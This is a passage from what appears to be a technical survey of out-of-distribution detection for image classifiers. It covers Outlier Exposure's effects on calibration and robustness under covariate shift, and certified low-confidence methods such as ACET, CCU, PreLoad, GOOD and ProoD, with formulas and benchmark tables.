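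The true outliers also lose influence, because they receive only a tenth of the penalty's weight. Raising λ to 5 restores their influence but lowers the highest possible r to 0.18 and the best prediction for the cat to 26%. An input equally common among familiar pictures and outliers would have an r of 0.17, barely below the cat's. With clean outliers and λ = 0.5, that input would have an r of 0.67 and the cat an r of 1. An ideal network could still distinguish 0.17 from 0.18, but a real one trained on limited data might not.

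If s is known, the labelled familiar data can be used to correct the penalty. The average over the unlabelled data is a mixture of the averages over familiar inputs and outliers, so

$$R_{\mathrm{out}} = \frac{R_{\mathrm{unlabelled}} - (1-s)\,R_{\mathrm{familiar}}}{s}$$

where each R is the average uniform penalty on that group. Suppose the penalty averages 1.9 on the unlabelled data and 2.0 on the familiar data. With s = 10%, the estimate for the outliers is 1.0. With s = 20%, it would be 1.5, so a wrong guess about the share of outliers changes the answer considerably. Division by s also magnifies random error, and an error of 0.05 in the unlabelled average becomes an error of 0.5 in the estimate.

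Another risk is that a flexible network trained on this estimate could lower it indefinitely by becoming ever more confident on the pictures it has memorised. The subtracted term rewards confident predictions on the labelled familiar pictures, and this reward has no upper limit because the uniform penalty has none. The familiar pictures in the unlabelled data cancel the reward in expectation, but not exactly in a finite sample.

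Success with deployment data also differs from the success claimed for OE, which is detecting kinds of outlier that were absent from training. With deployment data, the training and test outliers come from the same distribution, so W is zero and the detector doesn't have to generalise to a new kind. That may be just what an operator wants, as long as next month's outliers resemble this month's. If a new kind appears, W is no longer zero, and detection again depends on how well what the detector learned from one set of outliers applies to another.

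## Effects on accuracy, calibration and familiar classes in new conditions

Training on outliers can also change how a classifier treats inputs it should label. It may become less accurate on ordinary test data, or its confidence may become a worse guide to whether it is right. It may also lose accuracy on familiar classes under covariate shift, such as a cat photographed in fog. A study that measures only one of these effects can easily miss the others.

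### Accuracy and calibration on familiar data

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence, for example, 80% should be correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts n predictions by confidence into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, giving larger bins more weight:

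$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose a classifier makes 60 predictions with 95% confidence and gets 90% of them right, and makes another 40 with 70% confidence and gets 75% right. Confidence and accuracy differ by five points in each bin, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 5%, although the classifier is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second.

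Kristiadi and colleagues measured accuracy and ECE, with 15 bins, for the networks they had trained with and without outliers. The table gives accuracy, then ECE:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 94.8% / 10.0% | 76.7% / 14.3% |
| Ordinary network with OE | 94.6% / 13.2% | 76.7% / 15.0% |
| Variational Bayes, no outliers | 94.9% / 5.8% | 75.4% / 8.3% |
| Variational Bayes, OE likelihood | 94.8% / 4.6% | 74.2% / 8.9% |
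| Laplace, no outliers | 94.8% / 7.5% | 76.6% / 8.3% |
| Laplace, mixed labels | 94.8% / 6.9% | 76.5% / 4.4% |
| Laplace, none class | 94.0% / 6.6% | 76.2% / 6.1% |
| Deep ensemble, no outliers | 95.7% / 4.5% | 80.0% / 1.9% |

Outlier Exposure (OE) hardly changed accuracy. The loss of 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 is about 16 of the 8,000 test pictures, too few to attribute to the outliers when each method has only one trained network. Hendrycks and colleagues found that fine-tuning with OE raised the error rate by a similar amount, from 5.16% to 5.27%. They had chosen λ partly to keep this increase negligible. Their network trained with outliers from the start had an error rate of 4.26%, lower than the ordinary network's.

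Calibration on CIFAR-10 got worse, and overconfidence can't fully explain this. The network was 94.6% accurate, so it could be overconfident by at most 5.4 points on average, even if it were always 100% confident. At least 7.8 points of its 13.2% ECE must therefore come from underconfidence. The same calculation gives at least 4.8 points of underconfidence for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and at least 5.8 points for an ordinary network that classified 99.4% of handwritten digits correctly. Underconfidence in ordinary networks is surprising because ordinary training tends to push confidence towards 100%, so the absolute ECE values deserve some caution.

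The OE loss should make a classifier underconfident where familiar data and training outliers overlap. In the earlier example, pictures of the plush cat are always labeled "cat" in the familiar data, but the best prediction under OE gives "cat" a probability of only 2/3. The calibration gap for these pictures, measured on familiar inputs alone, is therefore 33 percentage points.

Lower confidence can also improve calibration if the ordinary network is overconfident. In the same study, OE reduced the ECE from 20.8% to 13.0% for a film review classifier and from 17.2% to 9.4% for a question classifier. It slightly improved calibration on handwritten digits and clothing but worsened it on house numbers.

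Most of the improvement in calibration on CIFAR-10 came from Bayesian inference, since variational Bayes already had an ECE of 5.8% without outliers. Adding outliers helped more in the Laplace network for CIFAR-100, and mixed labels nearly halved that network's ECE. An ensemble trained without outliers was still more accurate and better calibrated than any of these networks.

### Calibration when the test includes outliers

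Hendrycks and colleagues reported that OE improves calibration, but they measured calibration on an equal mixture of familiar inputs and outliers. They counted every prediction on an outlier as wrong, because the correct label isn't among the classes. They also adjusted the softmax temperature of the networks trained with and without OE on held-out familiar data, which can correct confidence that is consistently too high or too low.

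With this mixture, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 12.6% to 5.6% for CIFAR-10 and from 11.3% to 6.5% for CIFAR-100. These figures use the expected calibration error (ECE) formula with bins of about 100 predictions. The root-mean-square gap, which gives large gaps more weight, fell from 19.4% to 9.3% for CIFAR-10.

Outlier exposure (OE) can improve calibration on a mixture of familiar inputs and outliers while worsening it on familiar inputs alone. Suppose an ordinary classifier is right on 95% of familiar inputs, and its average confidence is 95% on those inputs and 70% on outliers, where every prediction counts as wrong. OE lowers these confidences to 88% and 30% without changing accuracy. If familiar inputs and outliers fall into separate bins, the expected calibration error (ECE) on familiar inputs rises from zero to 7%. On an equal mixture, it falls from 35%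 to 18.5% because the improvement on outliers is much larger than the loss on familiar inputs.

Where familiar data and outliers overlap, no classifier can be calibrated both on familiar data alone and on a mixture of the two. For example, if an input is equally common in both groups and is always a cat when familiar, the correct confidence in "cat" is 100% on familiar data alone and 50% on an equal mixture. Adjusting the temperature can't remove this conflict, because the correct confidence depends on how common outliers are.

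Hendrycks and colleagues also rescaled the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which can't otherwise fall below 1/K:

$$s' = \frac{s_{\mathrm{MSP}}-1/K}{1-1/K}$$

This rescaling helps because, when the classifier makes the best prediction under OE, s′ equals r for any input whose class would be certain if it were familiar. Here r is the probability that the input is familiar when there are λ outliers for every familiar input. The rescaling lowered the root-mean-square error for CIFAR-10 from 9.3% to 6.7%.

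### Familiar classes under covariate shift

A classifier can keep its accuracy on ordinary test pictures but become worse at recognising the same classes in new conditions. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, an extended version of the ICML conference paper *Position* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025), tests for this decline.

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, with and without OE, and averaged the results over three training runs. They used λ = 0.5 and took the outliers from TIN-597, a collection of small pictures from 597 ImageNet classes. They then tested the networks on three datasets with familiar classes:

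- STL-10, restricted to the nine classes it shares with CIFAR-10
- CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes but includes pictures from ImageNet
- CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 corruptions to the original test pictures, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression

OE lowered accuracy by over 10% across these datasets. It also significantly lowered accuracy on ordinary test data, unlike in the studies above.

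Li and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to training the network to be highly uncertain on a large and varied set of pictures. Uncertainty alone doesn't explain the drop, because a network that gives 34% to cat and 33% to each of two other classes still labels a cat correctly. Accuracy falls only if another class overtakes the correct one. This could happen if a picture of a cat in new conditions resembles the training outliers so closely that the network gives the classes nearly equal logits, and small errors then determine the label.

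The choice of training outliers may have made the problem worse. STL-10 and part of CINIC-10 come from ImageNet, as do those outliers, so the network could have learned to treat the look of shrunken ImageNet pictures as a sign of an outlier. CIFAR-10-C is a better test of robustness because its pictures don't come from ImageNet.

*The Best of Both Worlds* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports the same kind of drawback in six detectors, trained with the uniform penalty, energy margins, a Bayesian method and three newer methods called WOODS, POEM and SCONE. All six were less accurate than an ordinarily trained network under covariate shift, and some lost about 15% of their accuracy with only slight noise.

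To explain this, Zhang and colleagues derive a lower bound on the average classification loss under covariate shift, $R_{\mathrm{shift}}$:

$$R_{\mathrm{shift}} \;\ge\; C - \sqrt{2\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\mathrm{test}}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p(x))\big]} - 2d$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{test}}$ is the distribution of test outliers and $C$ is a constant that depends on the network family and the data. The distance $d$ measures how much more two networks from that family can disagree on shifted inputs than on outliers. More uniform predictions on outliers shrink the middle term and raise the bound. If the average KL penalty falls from 1.30 (its value for the teapot) to zero, the bound rises by 1.61.

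The theorem supports the intuition but doesn't establish how large the harm is. Flexible networks could make d close to its maximum of 1. Even if a tenth of the outliers were indistinguishable from shifted familiar inputs, d could be 0.9, which would subtract 1.8 from the bound. Depending on C, the bound could then be negative and rule out nothing. The bound also concerns the classification loss, which can rise when confidence falls even if every predicted label stays correct.

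Calibration can improve under the same shifts that reduce accuracy. Kristiadi and colleagues found that outlier training improved the calibration of both ordinary and Bayesian networks on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, making them competitive with a deep ensemble at the more severe corruption levels. The "none" class did less well than the other outlier likelihoods. A plausible reason is that corrupted pictures look more like outliers, so the network gives "none" some of the probability that belongs to the correct class.

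### The wrong-question argument

Li and colleagues see the loss of robustness as part of a broader problem. They assume that a detector should determine whether an input comes from a different distribution. A classifier trained only on familiar data may not keep the details that would reveal this, as when a network mistakes a fox for a dog.

A score based on feature distance measures whether an input's features are unusual, but an outlier can have ordinary features. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then used dogs as outliers. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', and Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from familiar pictures with an AUROC of only 53.7%.

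Even when the features contain enough information, the detector may fail to single out the useful ones. For networks trained on ImageNet, using the test outliers to choose the most useful feature directions raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by over 10 points on average. But the best directions for one set of outliers made others harder to detect, so an operator couldn't choose them in advance.

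Scores based on logits measure uncertainty about which known class applies. This uncertainty can be high for a familiar picture that contains several objects. MSP separated ImageNet pictures with several valid labels from pictures of unfamiliar classes with an AUROC of only about 60%. Uncertainty can also be low for an outlier. A small network trained on automobiles and trucks confidently labelled dogs as trucks. Across 14 larger networks and three sets of outliers, MSP accepted 66.5% of the outliers on average.

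In their view, no score can repair this mismatch, and neither can Bayesian inference, because with unlimited familiar data the uncertainty about the weights disappears while outliers remain possible. Outlier Exposure (OE) adds information about outliers, but its network can still output only probabilities for the known classes.

They regard a "none" class as the most natural remedy, provided the training outliers are representative of those that will appear in use. In one test, they trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the only training outliers. It identified bottles and cans, which resemble cups, as outliers, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

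### Replies to the argument

If a detector's purpose is to prevent wrong labels, it only needs to flag inputs that the classifier can't label correctly, and may not need to determine where they came from. Such a detector should accept a photo of a cat in fog if the classifier recognises the cat, and it may be sensible to flag an ambiguous picture even if it is familiar.

Whether a detector has failed can depend on its purpose, as in Li and colleagues' test of a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Using logit-based scores, the model accepted at least 95% of examples from SNLI, a dataset built from image captions, and they count these as missed outliers. But SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so this is a covariate shift. Whether the model should have flagged those examples depends on how many it labelled correctly rather than on where they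 came from.

This reply doesn't work for a classifier that confidently labels dogs as trucks, because those labels are wrong and uncertainty about the known classes doesn't reveal the error. Under the narrower purpose, some apparent errors therefore no longer count as errors, but the most dangerous ones still do.

Not every detector should accept all covariate shifts. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) describes studies that treat all shifted inputs as familiar, others that treat them all as outliers, and newer ones that decide case by case. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues for flagging shifts that make predictions unreliable. The artefacts in its tests substantially reduced classification accuracy, so it would have been unsafe to accept those inputs merely because their classes were familiar.

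Another reply is that deciding whether an input comes from another distribution requires some assumption about that distribution. The probability r that an input is familiar depends on the density of the outliers as well as that of the familiar data, so a detector with only a model of the familiar data can't compute r, however good that model is. Li and colleagues make the same point against generative models. A discriminator or a none class estimates r for the training outliers, so the main objection to these methods is that those outliers may be unrepresentative. The test with cups and skyscrapers shows that two kinds of outlier can be too few, but not that a large and varied collection would also fail.

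The word "irreducible" also overstates part of the evidence. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on both familiar inputs and test outliers to estimate the best possible result from a network's features, but a nonlinear detector might separate features that a linear one can't. Larger models reduce the problem. On unfamiliar ImageNet classes, a detector that used the largest logit as its score accepted 84.6% of outliers with a ResNet-18 but 44.8% with DINOv2, a much larger pretrained model. That error rate is still high, but the features became more useful for detection without any change to the scoring method.

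### Methods for keeping both

The safest way to preserve classification accuracy is to leave the classifier's weights unchanged and train a separate discriminator, as in the experiments of Bitterwolf and colleagues. The classifier then gives the same labels as before, including under covariate shift. But the discriminator may reject inputs that the classifier labels correctly. If the classifier correctly labels 80 of 100 foggy pictures and the discriminator rejects 40 of those 80, the user receives only 40 correct labels.

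Classification accuracy and detection have to be judged together. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) proposes a measure, Outlier-Aware Accuracy, to reflect the tension between recognising shifted inputs and detecting the shift. The paper tests covariate shift on corrupted ImageNet pictures and on ImageNet-R, which contains renditions such as drawings. It tests semantic shift separately.

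Zhang and colleagues try to avoid the trade-off by changing what the network learns from outliers. Their method, Decoupled Uncertainty Learning (DUL), separates uncertainty about whether the input fits the training distribution from the overall uncertainty of the prediction. The Dirichlet outputs of prior networks show why this is possible. With three classes, α = (90, 5, 5) and α = (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) both give an average prediction of 90% for the first class, but the second distribution is much more spread out. A detector could use the spread to flag an input, so the class prediction would not have to be uniform.

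In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, DUL was the only method trained on outliers that did not lose accuracy under covariate shift relative to the ordinary network. SCONE, which aims to balance detection and robustness, still lost some. Zhang and colleagues also report state-of-the-art detection for DUL and call it the first method to combine this with robustness. These results are good evidence that making predictions uniform isn't the only way to learn from outliers, though they come from the method's own developers.

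Post-hoc methods pose less of a risk to accuracy. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares methods that alter a trained network's activations to improve its detection score. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, all of them matched the unmodified network's average accuracy. One version of RAS, the paper's own method, was more accurate than the unmodified network on some corruptions, such as changes in contrast, but less accurate on others.

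The same paper also reports "full-spectrum" tests on ImageNet, which require the detector to accept shifted pictures of familiar classes while rejecting unfamiliar ones. RAS did about as well as most of the other post-hoc methods, and ASH, an earlier method that also modifies activations, did best. Stable classification accuracy therefore did not distinguish the methods, which still differed in how well they separated familiar classes in new conditions from outliers.

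## Proving low confidence on outliers

The detection rates in the earlier sections were measured on outliers that researchers collected or generated, whereas a proof can cover infinitely many inputs, including ones that nobody has tested. A far-away guarantee limits a classifier's confidence as an input moves infinitely far from the training data. A neighbourhood guarantee limits its confidence on every slightly altered version of a particular outlier. Neither guarantee implies the other. For example, a classifier can be uncertain far from the training data and still become confident when someone changes a few pixels in an outlier image, such as a photo of a chimpanzee.

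### Why ReLU networks become certain far away

Work on confidence far from the training data began with a negative result. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, by Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, proves that a ReLU classifier's confidence approaches 100% as an input moves away from the data in almost any direction.

A ReLU unit passes on its input if that is positive and otherwise outputs zero. As long as no unit switches between these two states, each logit is an affine function of the input, which means a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. The network therefore divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, with one affine function per logit in each. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can't return to it. Now take an input x and follow the ray αx as α grows. The ray can cross only finitely many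 regions, so beyond some point it stays in the same one forever. There the logits are

$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_k\cdot x + a_k$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are the weights and the constant for class k in that region. The gap between two logits then changes linearly with α. If class k has the largest slope $v_k\cdot x$, its lead over every other class grows without limit, and

$$p_k(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{l\neq k} e^{-\alpha (v_k-v_l)\cdot x \,-\,(a_k-a_l)}} \;\longrightarrow\; 1$$

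Suppose the logits far out along some ray are 0.3α + 1 for cat and 0.1α + 2 for dog. At α = 5 both are 2.5, so each class gets a probability of 50%. The probability of cat is 73% at α = 10, 95% at α = 20 and 99.99% at α = 50.

The proof requires that no two classes have identical weights $v_k$ in the outermost regions. A random direction then has zero probability of producing a tie for the largest slope. Dividing the logits by a temperature makes the slopes smaller but doesn't change the limit. Training on outliers near the data doesn't change it either, so there is little reason to expect low confidence on a GAN's boundary examples to spread outwards.

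The theorem concerns the classifier's probabilities, not its logits, so a detector could still flag inputs whose logits are much larger than any in training. At α = 50, for example, the cat logit is 16. Hein and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that no technique that works on the classifier's output can identify these inputs.

Some classifiers, such as radial basis function networks, have low confidence far from their training data. Each logit in such a network is a weighted sum of functions centred on the training examples. These functions all decay to zero with distance, so the logits approach zero and the prediction becomes uniform.

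The theorem doesn't cover images, because their pixel values are bounded, but an experiment suggests that the same mechanism affects them. Hein and colleagues multiplied each image of random noise by the smallest factor α that gave 99.9% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the median α was only 8.1. They then clipped the results to the valid range, which at that scale sets almost 90% of pixel values to the maximum. The network still gave more than 95% confidence to 99.9% of the clipped images.

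### Training on noise and on worst-case noise

The same paper proposes training methods to lower confidence. The simpler one, CEDA, fills half of every batch with noise images and penalises the logarithm of the largest class probability on them. Like the uniform penalty of Outlier Exposure (OE), this loss is lowest when all classes are equally probable. Half of the noise images are random pixels, and half are training images with their pixels shuffled. Hein and colleagues blur both kinds.

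Random sampling can easily miss confident predictions close to a noise image. ACET, the stronger method, therefore searches for them:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\mathrm{in}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim \mathrm{noise}}\Big[\max_{\lVert u-z\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\max_k\,\log p_k(u)\Big]$$

The condition under the maximum allows every pixel value to change by up to ε, here 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. For each noise image, ACET takes 40 gradient steps that raise the confidence and then trains the network on the altered image. The AUROCs for CIFAR-10 were:

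| Outliers | Ordinary network | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 82.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 3.5% | 3.2% | 99.9% |
| House numbers | 85.0% | 97.8% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.6% | 85.0% | 85.2% |

CEDA detected ordinary noise perfectly but almost never detected altered noise, so a method can score perfectly on sampled outliers and still fail on inputs very close to them. Neither CEDA nor ACET helped with CIFAR-100, whose images look nothing like noise. The classification error was 8.9% for both the ordinary network and CEDA, and 8.4% for ACET.

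The theorem still applies to ACET, because its network consists of ReLU units. ACET raised the median α for CIFAR-10 from 8.1 to 45.3 and reduced the share of clipped images with confidence above 95% from 99.9% to 3.4%. It also doesn't guarantee low confidence throughout a neighbourhood, because a gradient search can miss confident images that exist there.

### Density models for familiar data and outliers

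Meinke and Hein obtained a far-away guarantee by changing the architecture. Their method, CCU (for "certified certain uncertainty"), combines an ordinary classifier's probabilities $\pi_k(x)$ with explicit models of the two densities:

$$q_k(x) = \frac{\pi_k(x)\,p_{\mathrm{in}}(x) + \frac{\lambda}{K}\,p_{\mathrm{out}}(x)}{p_{\mathrm{in}}(x)+\lambda\,p_{\mathrm{out}}(x)}$$

This is the ideal prediction under OE, but in OE the network learns the balance between familiar data and outliers implicitly. CCU computes that balance from two mixtures of 100 Gaussians each, whose behaviour far from the training data is known. Training fits the classifier and both mixtures together by maximum likelihood.

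The bound comes from replacing $\pi_k$ with 1, the largest value it can have:

$$q_k(x) \;\le\; \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{K-1}{\lambda}\,\frac{p_{\mathrm{in}}(x)}{p_{\mathrm{out}}(x)}\right)$$

The bound no longer depends on the classifier, so the classifier's overconfidence doesn't matter. The remaining step is to make the ratio of the familiar density to the outlier density vanish far from the training data. Meinke and Hein do this by keeping every outlier Gaussian at least twice as wide as the widest familiar one, since a narrow Gaussian eventually falls off faster than a wide one.

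In one dimension, let each mixture be a single Gaussian centred at 0, with a standard deviation of 1 for familiar data and 2 for outliers. The density ratio at distance s is then $2e^{-0.375s^2}$. With ten classes and λ = 1, setting $\pi_k$ to 1 in the first formula gives an upper bound on every class probability of 70% at the centre, 15.8% at distance 3 and 10.0% at distance 5.

The same model gives a guarantee for all points within R of an outlier. The method finds an upper limit on the familiar density by moving each familiar centre closer by R, and a lower limit on the outlier density by moving each outlier centre away by R. For an outlier at distance 5 with R = 1, it uses a distance of 4 for the familiar density and 6 for the outlier density, which limits any class probability to 15.1%. This limit is valid but loose. The true maximum over those points is at most 10.4%, because no point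 can be at both distances from the same centre.

Meinke and Hein tested this on 200 noise images. Around each image, they took the largest neighbourhood in which they could certify that CCU's confidence was at most 1.1/K. They measured distance relative to the variation in the training data, so these neighbourhoods are large. For CIFAR-10, CCU's AUROC would be 94.7% even if its confidence reached that limit in all 200 neighbourhoods. An attack on OE in the same neighbourhoods reduced its AUROC to 0.0%. The test favoured CCU because it covered only regions where CCU's guarantee holds.

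On CIFAR-10, CCU's classification error was 5.8%, close to an ordinary network's 5.6%, but on CIFAR-100 it was 25.9%, compared with 23.3%. Its AUROC on unaltered photographs was similar to OE's. A more serious limitation is that a mixture of Gaussians is a poor model of photographs. When the same group later tried to certify CCU against changes of up to 0.01 per pixel, CCU's guaranteed AUROC was zero on every test set they reported for CIFAR-10, including uniform noise.

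### An extra logit that dominates far away

Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, obtain a far-away guarantee without density models. Their method, PreLoad, adds a none class whose logit depends on the squares of the last hidden layer's features $h_j$:

$$z_{K+1}(x) = \sum_j w_j\,h_j(x)^2 + b, \qquad w_j > 0$$

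The other logits depend on the features themselves, so if any feature keeps growing along a ray, the extra "none" logit eventually grows quadratically while the others grow at most linearly. Suppose there is a single feature h, the cat logit is 2h, and the none logit is 0.1h². The cat logit is larger until h reaches 20. At h = 30 the logits are 60 and 90, and the network assigns almost all the probability to the none class. The positive weights guarantee that the none logit eventually becomes the largest, but this may happen only very far along the ray. If the weight were 0.001 instead of 0.1, the none logit would overtake the cat logit only at h = 2,000.

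The theorem as stated requires that no two features have the same slope along the ray. Two ReLU features that both stay at zero break this condition, although the proof needs only one feature that grows. If all the features level off, a weaker theorem still keeps confidence in the original classes from approaching 100%, but that confidence could be as high as 99%.

Rashid and colleagues note that layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's features to a fixed spread, has a similar effect because it keeps the logits after it bounded. This matters for transformers, which normally use layer normalisation. Bounded logits again don't guarantee low confidence, since with two classes a gap of only 10 between the logits gives a probability of 99.995%.

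To test inputs far from the training data, Rashid and colleagues multiplied random noise by 10,000. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, CIFAR-10 networks trained with OE or fine-tuned with energy margins accepted all of these inputs, while PreLoad accepted none. Networks with an ordinary none class accepted 20% on average over five runs, with a standard error of 20 points, which is what you would get if one run accepted every input and the other four accepted none. A none class can therefore stay dominant far from the training data, as Vernekar and colleagues found in two dimensions, but ordinary training doesn't ensure it.

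The guarantee had little effect on ordinary outliers. Averaged over six test sets, PreLoad's FPR95 was 6.0% for CIFAR-10 and 25.9% for CIFAR-100, compared with 5.7% and 27.5% for the ordinary none class. Both differences are within the reported errors. PreLoad detects ordinary outliers well because it is trained on real outliers, as the other methods are.

### Interval bound propagation

A neighbourhood guarantee for photographs needs an upper limit on what a network can output when each pixel may vary a little. Interval bound propagation computes one by passing a range for each number through the network instead of a single value. With W⁺ for a layer's positive weights and W⁻ for its negative ones, the upper and lower limits after a ReLU layer are

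$$\overline{h} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^{+}\overline{x} + W^{-}\underline{x} + b\big), \qquad \underline{h} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^{+}\underline{x} + W^{-}\overline{x} + b\big)$$

To find the largest possible output, the method gives each input with a positive weight its highest value and each input with a negative weight its lowest.

Take a picture with two pixels, a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, that may each change by 0.1. Their ranges are 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.1 to 0.3. A small layer has two units:

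| Unit | Value for the original picture | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(2a − b) | 0.8 | 2(0.4) − 0.3 = 0.5 | 2(0.6) − 0.1 = 1.1 |
| ReLU(3b − a) | 0.1 | 3(0.1) − 0.6 < 0, so 0 | 3(0.3) − 0.4 = 0.5 |

If the next layer adds the two units, the limit on its output is 1.6, but the true maximum is 1.2, at a = 0.6 and b = 0.3. The limit is too high because it uses b = 0.1 for one unit and b = 0.3 for the other, although b can have only one value in any picture. Such errors accumulate from layer to layer, so the limits are often useless for a network that wasn't trained to keep them small.

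### GOOD

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, train a classifier to keep these limits low around outliers. Their method is called GOOD, short for "guaranteed out-of-distribution detection". For every pair of classes, interval bounds give a limit $D_{kl}$ on how far the logit of class k can exceed that of class l anywhere in the neighbourhood. The confidence is then at most

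$$\max_k \frac{1}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{-D_{kl}}}, \qquad D_{kk}=0$$

With ten classes, if no logit can exceed another by more than 1, the confidence can't exceed 23.2%.

Early in training, the limits are so large that minimising this expression directly fails numerically. GOOD instead minimises $\log(1+D_{\max}^2/2)$ on the training outliers, where $D_{\max}$ is the largest of the $D_{kl}$. A limit of 1,000 gives a loss of 13.1 and a limit of 1 gives 0.41, so the loss stays manageable at first and small improvements still reduce it later. GOOD also enlarges the neighbourhood gradually during training.

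Bitterwolf and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images as outliers. The dataset still contained pictures of the CIFAR-10 classes, which probably lowered the confidence on familiar pictures too. They therefore also trained versions that apply the worst-case loss only to the pictures in each outlier batch with the lowest upper limits on confidence. GOOD-80 applies it to 80% of the batch and computes the loss for the rest on the unaltered pictures.

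The table gives three AUROCs. The "attacked" AUROC is computed after a search alters each outlier to raise the classifier's confidence, and the "guaranteed" AUROC uses the proven upper limit on that confidence. The true worst-case AUROC lies between these two.

| Version | Familiar data → outliers | Largest pixel change | Accuracy | Unaltered | Attacked | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
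| GOOD-100 | handwritten digits → letters | 0.3 | 98.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% | 3.3% |
| GOOD-100 | house numbers → CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 96.3% | 99.7% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| GOOD-80 | CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 90.1% | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| GOOD-100 | CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 90.1% | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |

The house-number result is a strong certificate, because the network never trained on those CIFAR-10 pictures and was slightly more accurate than an ordinary network. The guarantee for letters is almost useless, although GOOD detected unaltered letters better than OE, which reached 92.7%. On CIFAR-10, GOOD-80's guaranteed 42.3% is below chance, but OE fell to 11.0% under attack, so GOOD-80 is provably more robust. The tradeoff is that GOOD-80 did worse on unaltered pictures than OE, which reached 92.4%.

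The 90.1% accuracy matches that of an ordinary network with the same design. But that design is shallow, because interval bounds become too loose in deep networks. A standard ResNet-18, which is deeper, reaches 95%. Training GOOD on CIFAR-100 with the CIFAR-10 settings produced classifiers with less than 25% accuracy.

### ProoD

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoid this cost by certifying a small discriminator and leaving the classifier alone. Their method, ProoD, uses CCU's formula but gets r, the probability that an input is familiar, from the discriminator instead of two density models. The confidence is then at most

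$$\frac{1}{K} + \Big(1-\frac{1}{K}\Big)\,r(x)$$

Interval bounds give an upper limit on r in a neighbourhood of each outlier. If that limit is 0.2 and there are ten classes, the confidence can't exceed 28% anywhere in the neighbourhood, whatever the classifier outputs. The method only has to bound one output, rather than the difference between every pair of logits, so it works with many classes and with any classifier.

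Meinke and colleagues train a five-layer discriminator with the usual binary loss, but for outliers they compute the loss from the upper bound on the discriminator's logit g. They then freeze the discriminator and train the classifier with the OE loss on the combined prediction $q_k$.

Requiring all the weights in the discriminator's last layer to be negative adds a guarantee for inputs far from the training data. The ReLU features before that layer can't fall below zero, so once the network is affine along a ray, each feature either stays constant or grows. If at least one grows, g falls without bound, r goes to zero and the prediction becomes uniform. Meinke and colleagues searched for directions in which no feature grows, and r went to zero in all 100 directions the search produced.

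GOOD has no such proof, but its confidence also stayed low in every far-away direction they examined. All the units in its last hidden layer had switched off, which made its output constant. Hein and colleagues had considered this exception to their theorem hardly imaginable in a normally trained network, though GOOD's training isn't normal.

The discriminator trains as if half of all inputs were worst-case outliers, so it tends to give low values of r even to familiar inputs. ProoD corrects for this by adding a constant Δ to g, which weakens the guarantee. With Δ = 3, a limit of 0.2 on r becomes 0.83, and the limit on the confidence rises from 28% to 85%. Δ can't be learned during training, because training would keep raising it to increase confidence on familiar inputs until no guarantee was left. Meinke and colleagues instead chose it using held-out pictures from the same source as the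 training outliers.

They retrained the earlier methods with OpenImages as the outliers. The results below are for CIFAR-10, with house numbers as test outliers and pixel changes of up to 0.01:

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, attacked | AUROC, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 95.0% | 93.8% | 0.3% | none |
| OE | 94.9% | 97.3% | 0.0% | none |
| ACET | 93.4% | 99.3% | 4.6% | none |
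| GOOD-80 | 87.4% | 90.8% | 76.8% | 43.4% |
| ProoD's discriminator alone | not a classifier | 72.6% | 66.4% | 65.6% |
| ProoD, Δ = 3 | 95.0% | 98.3% | 54.1% | 53.3% |

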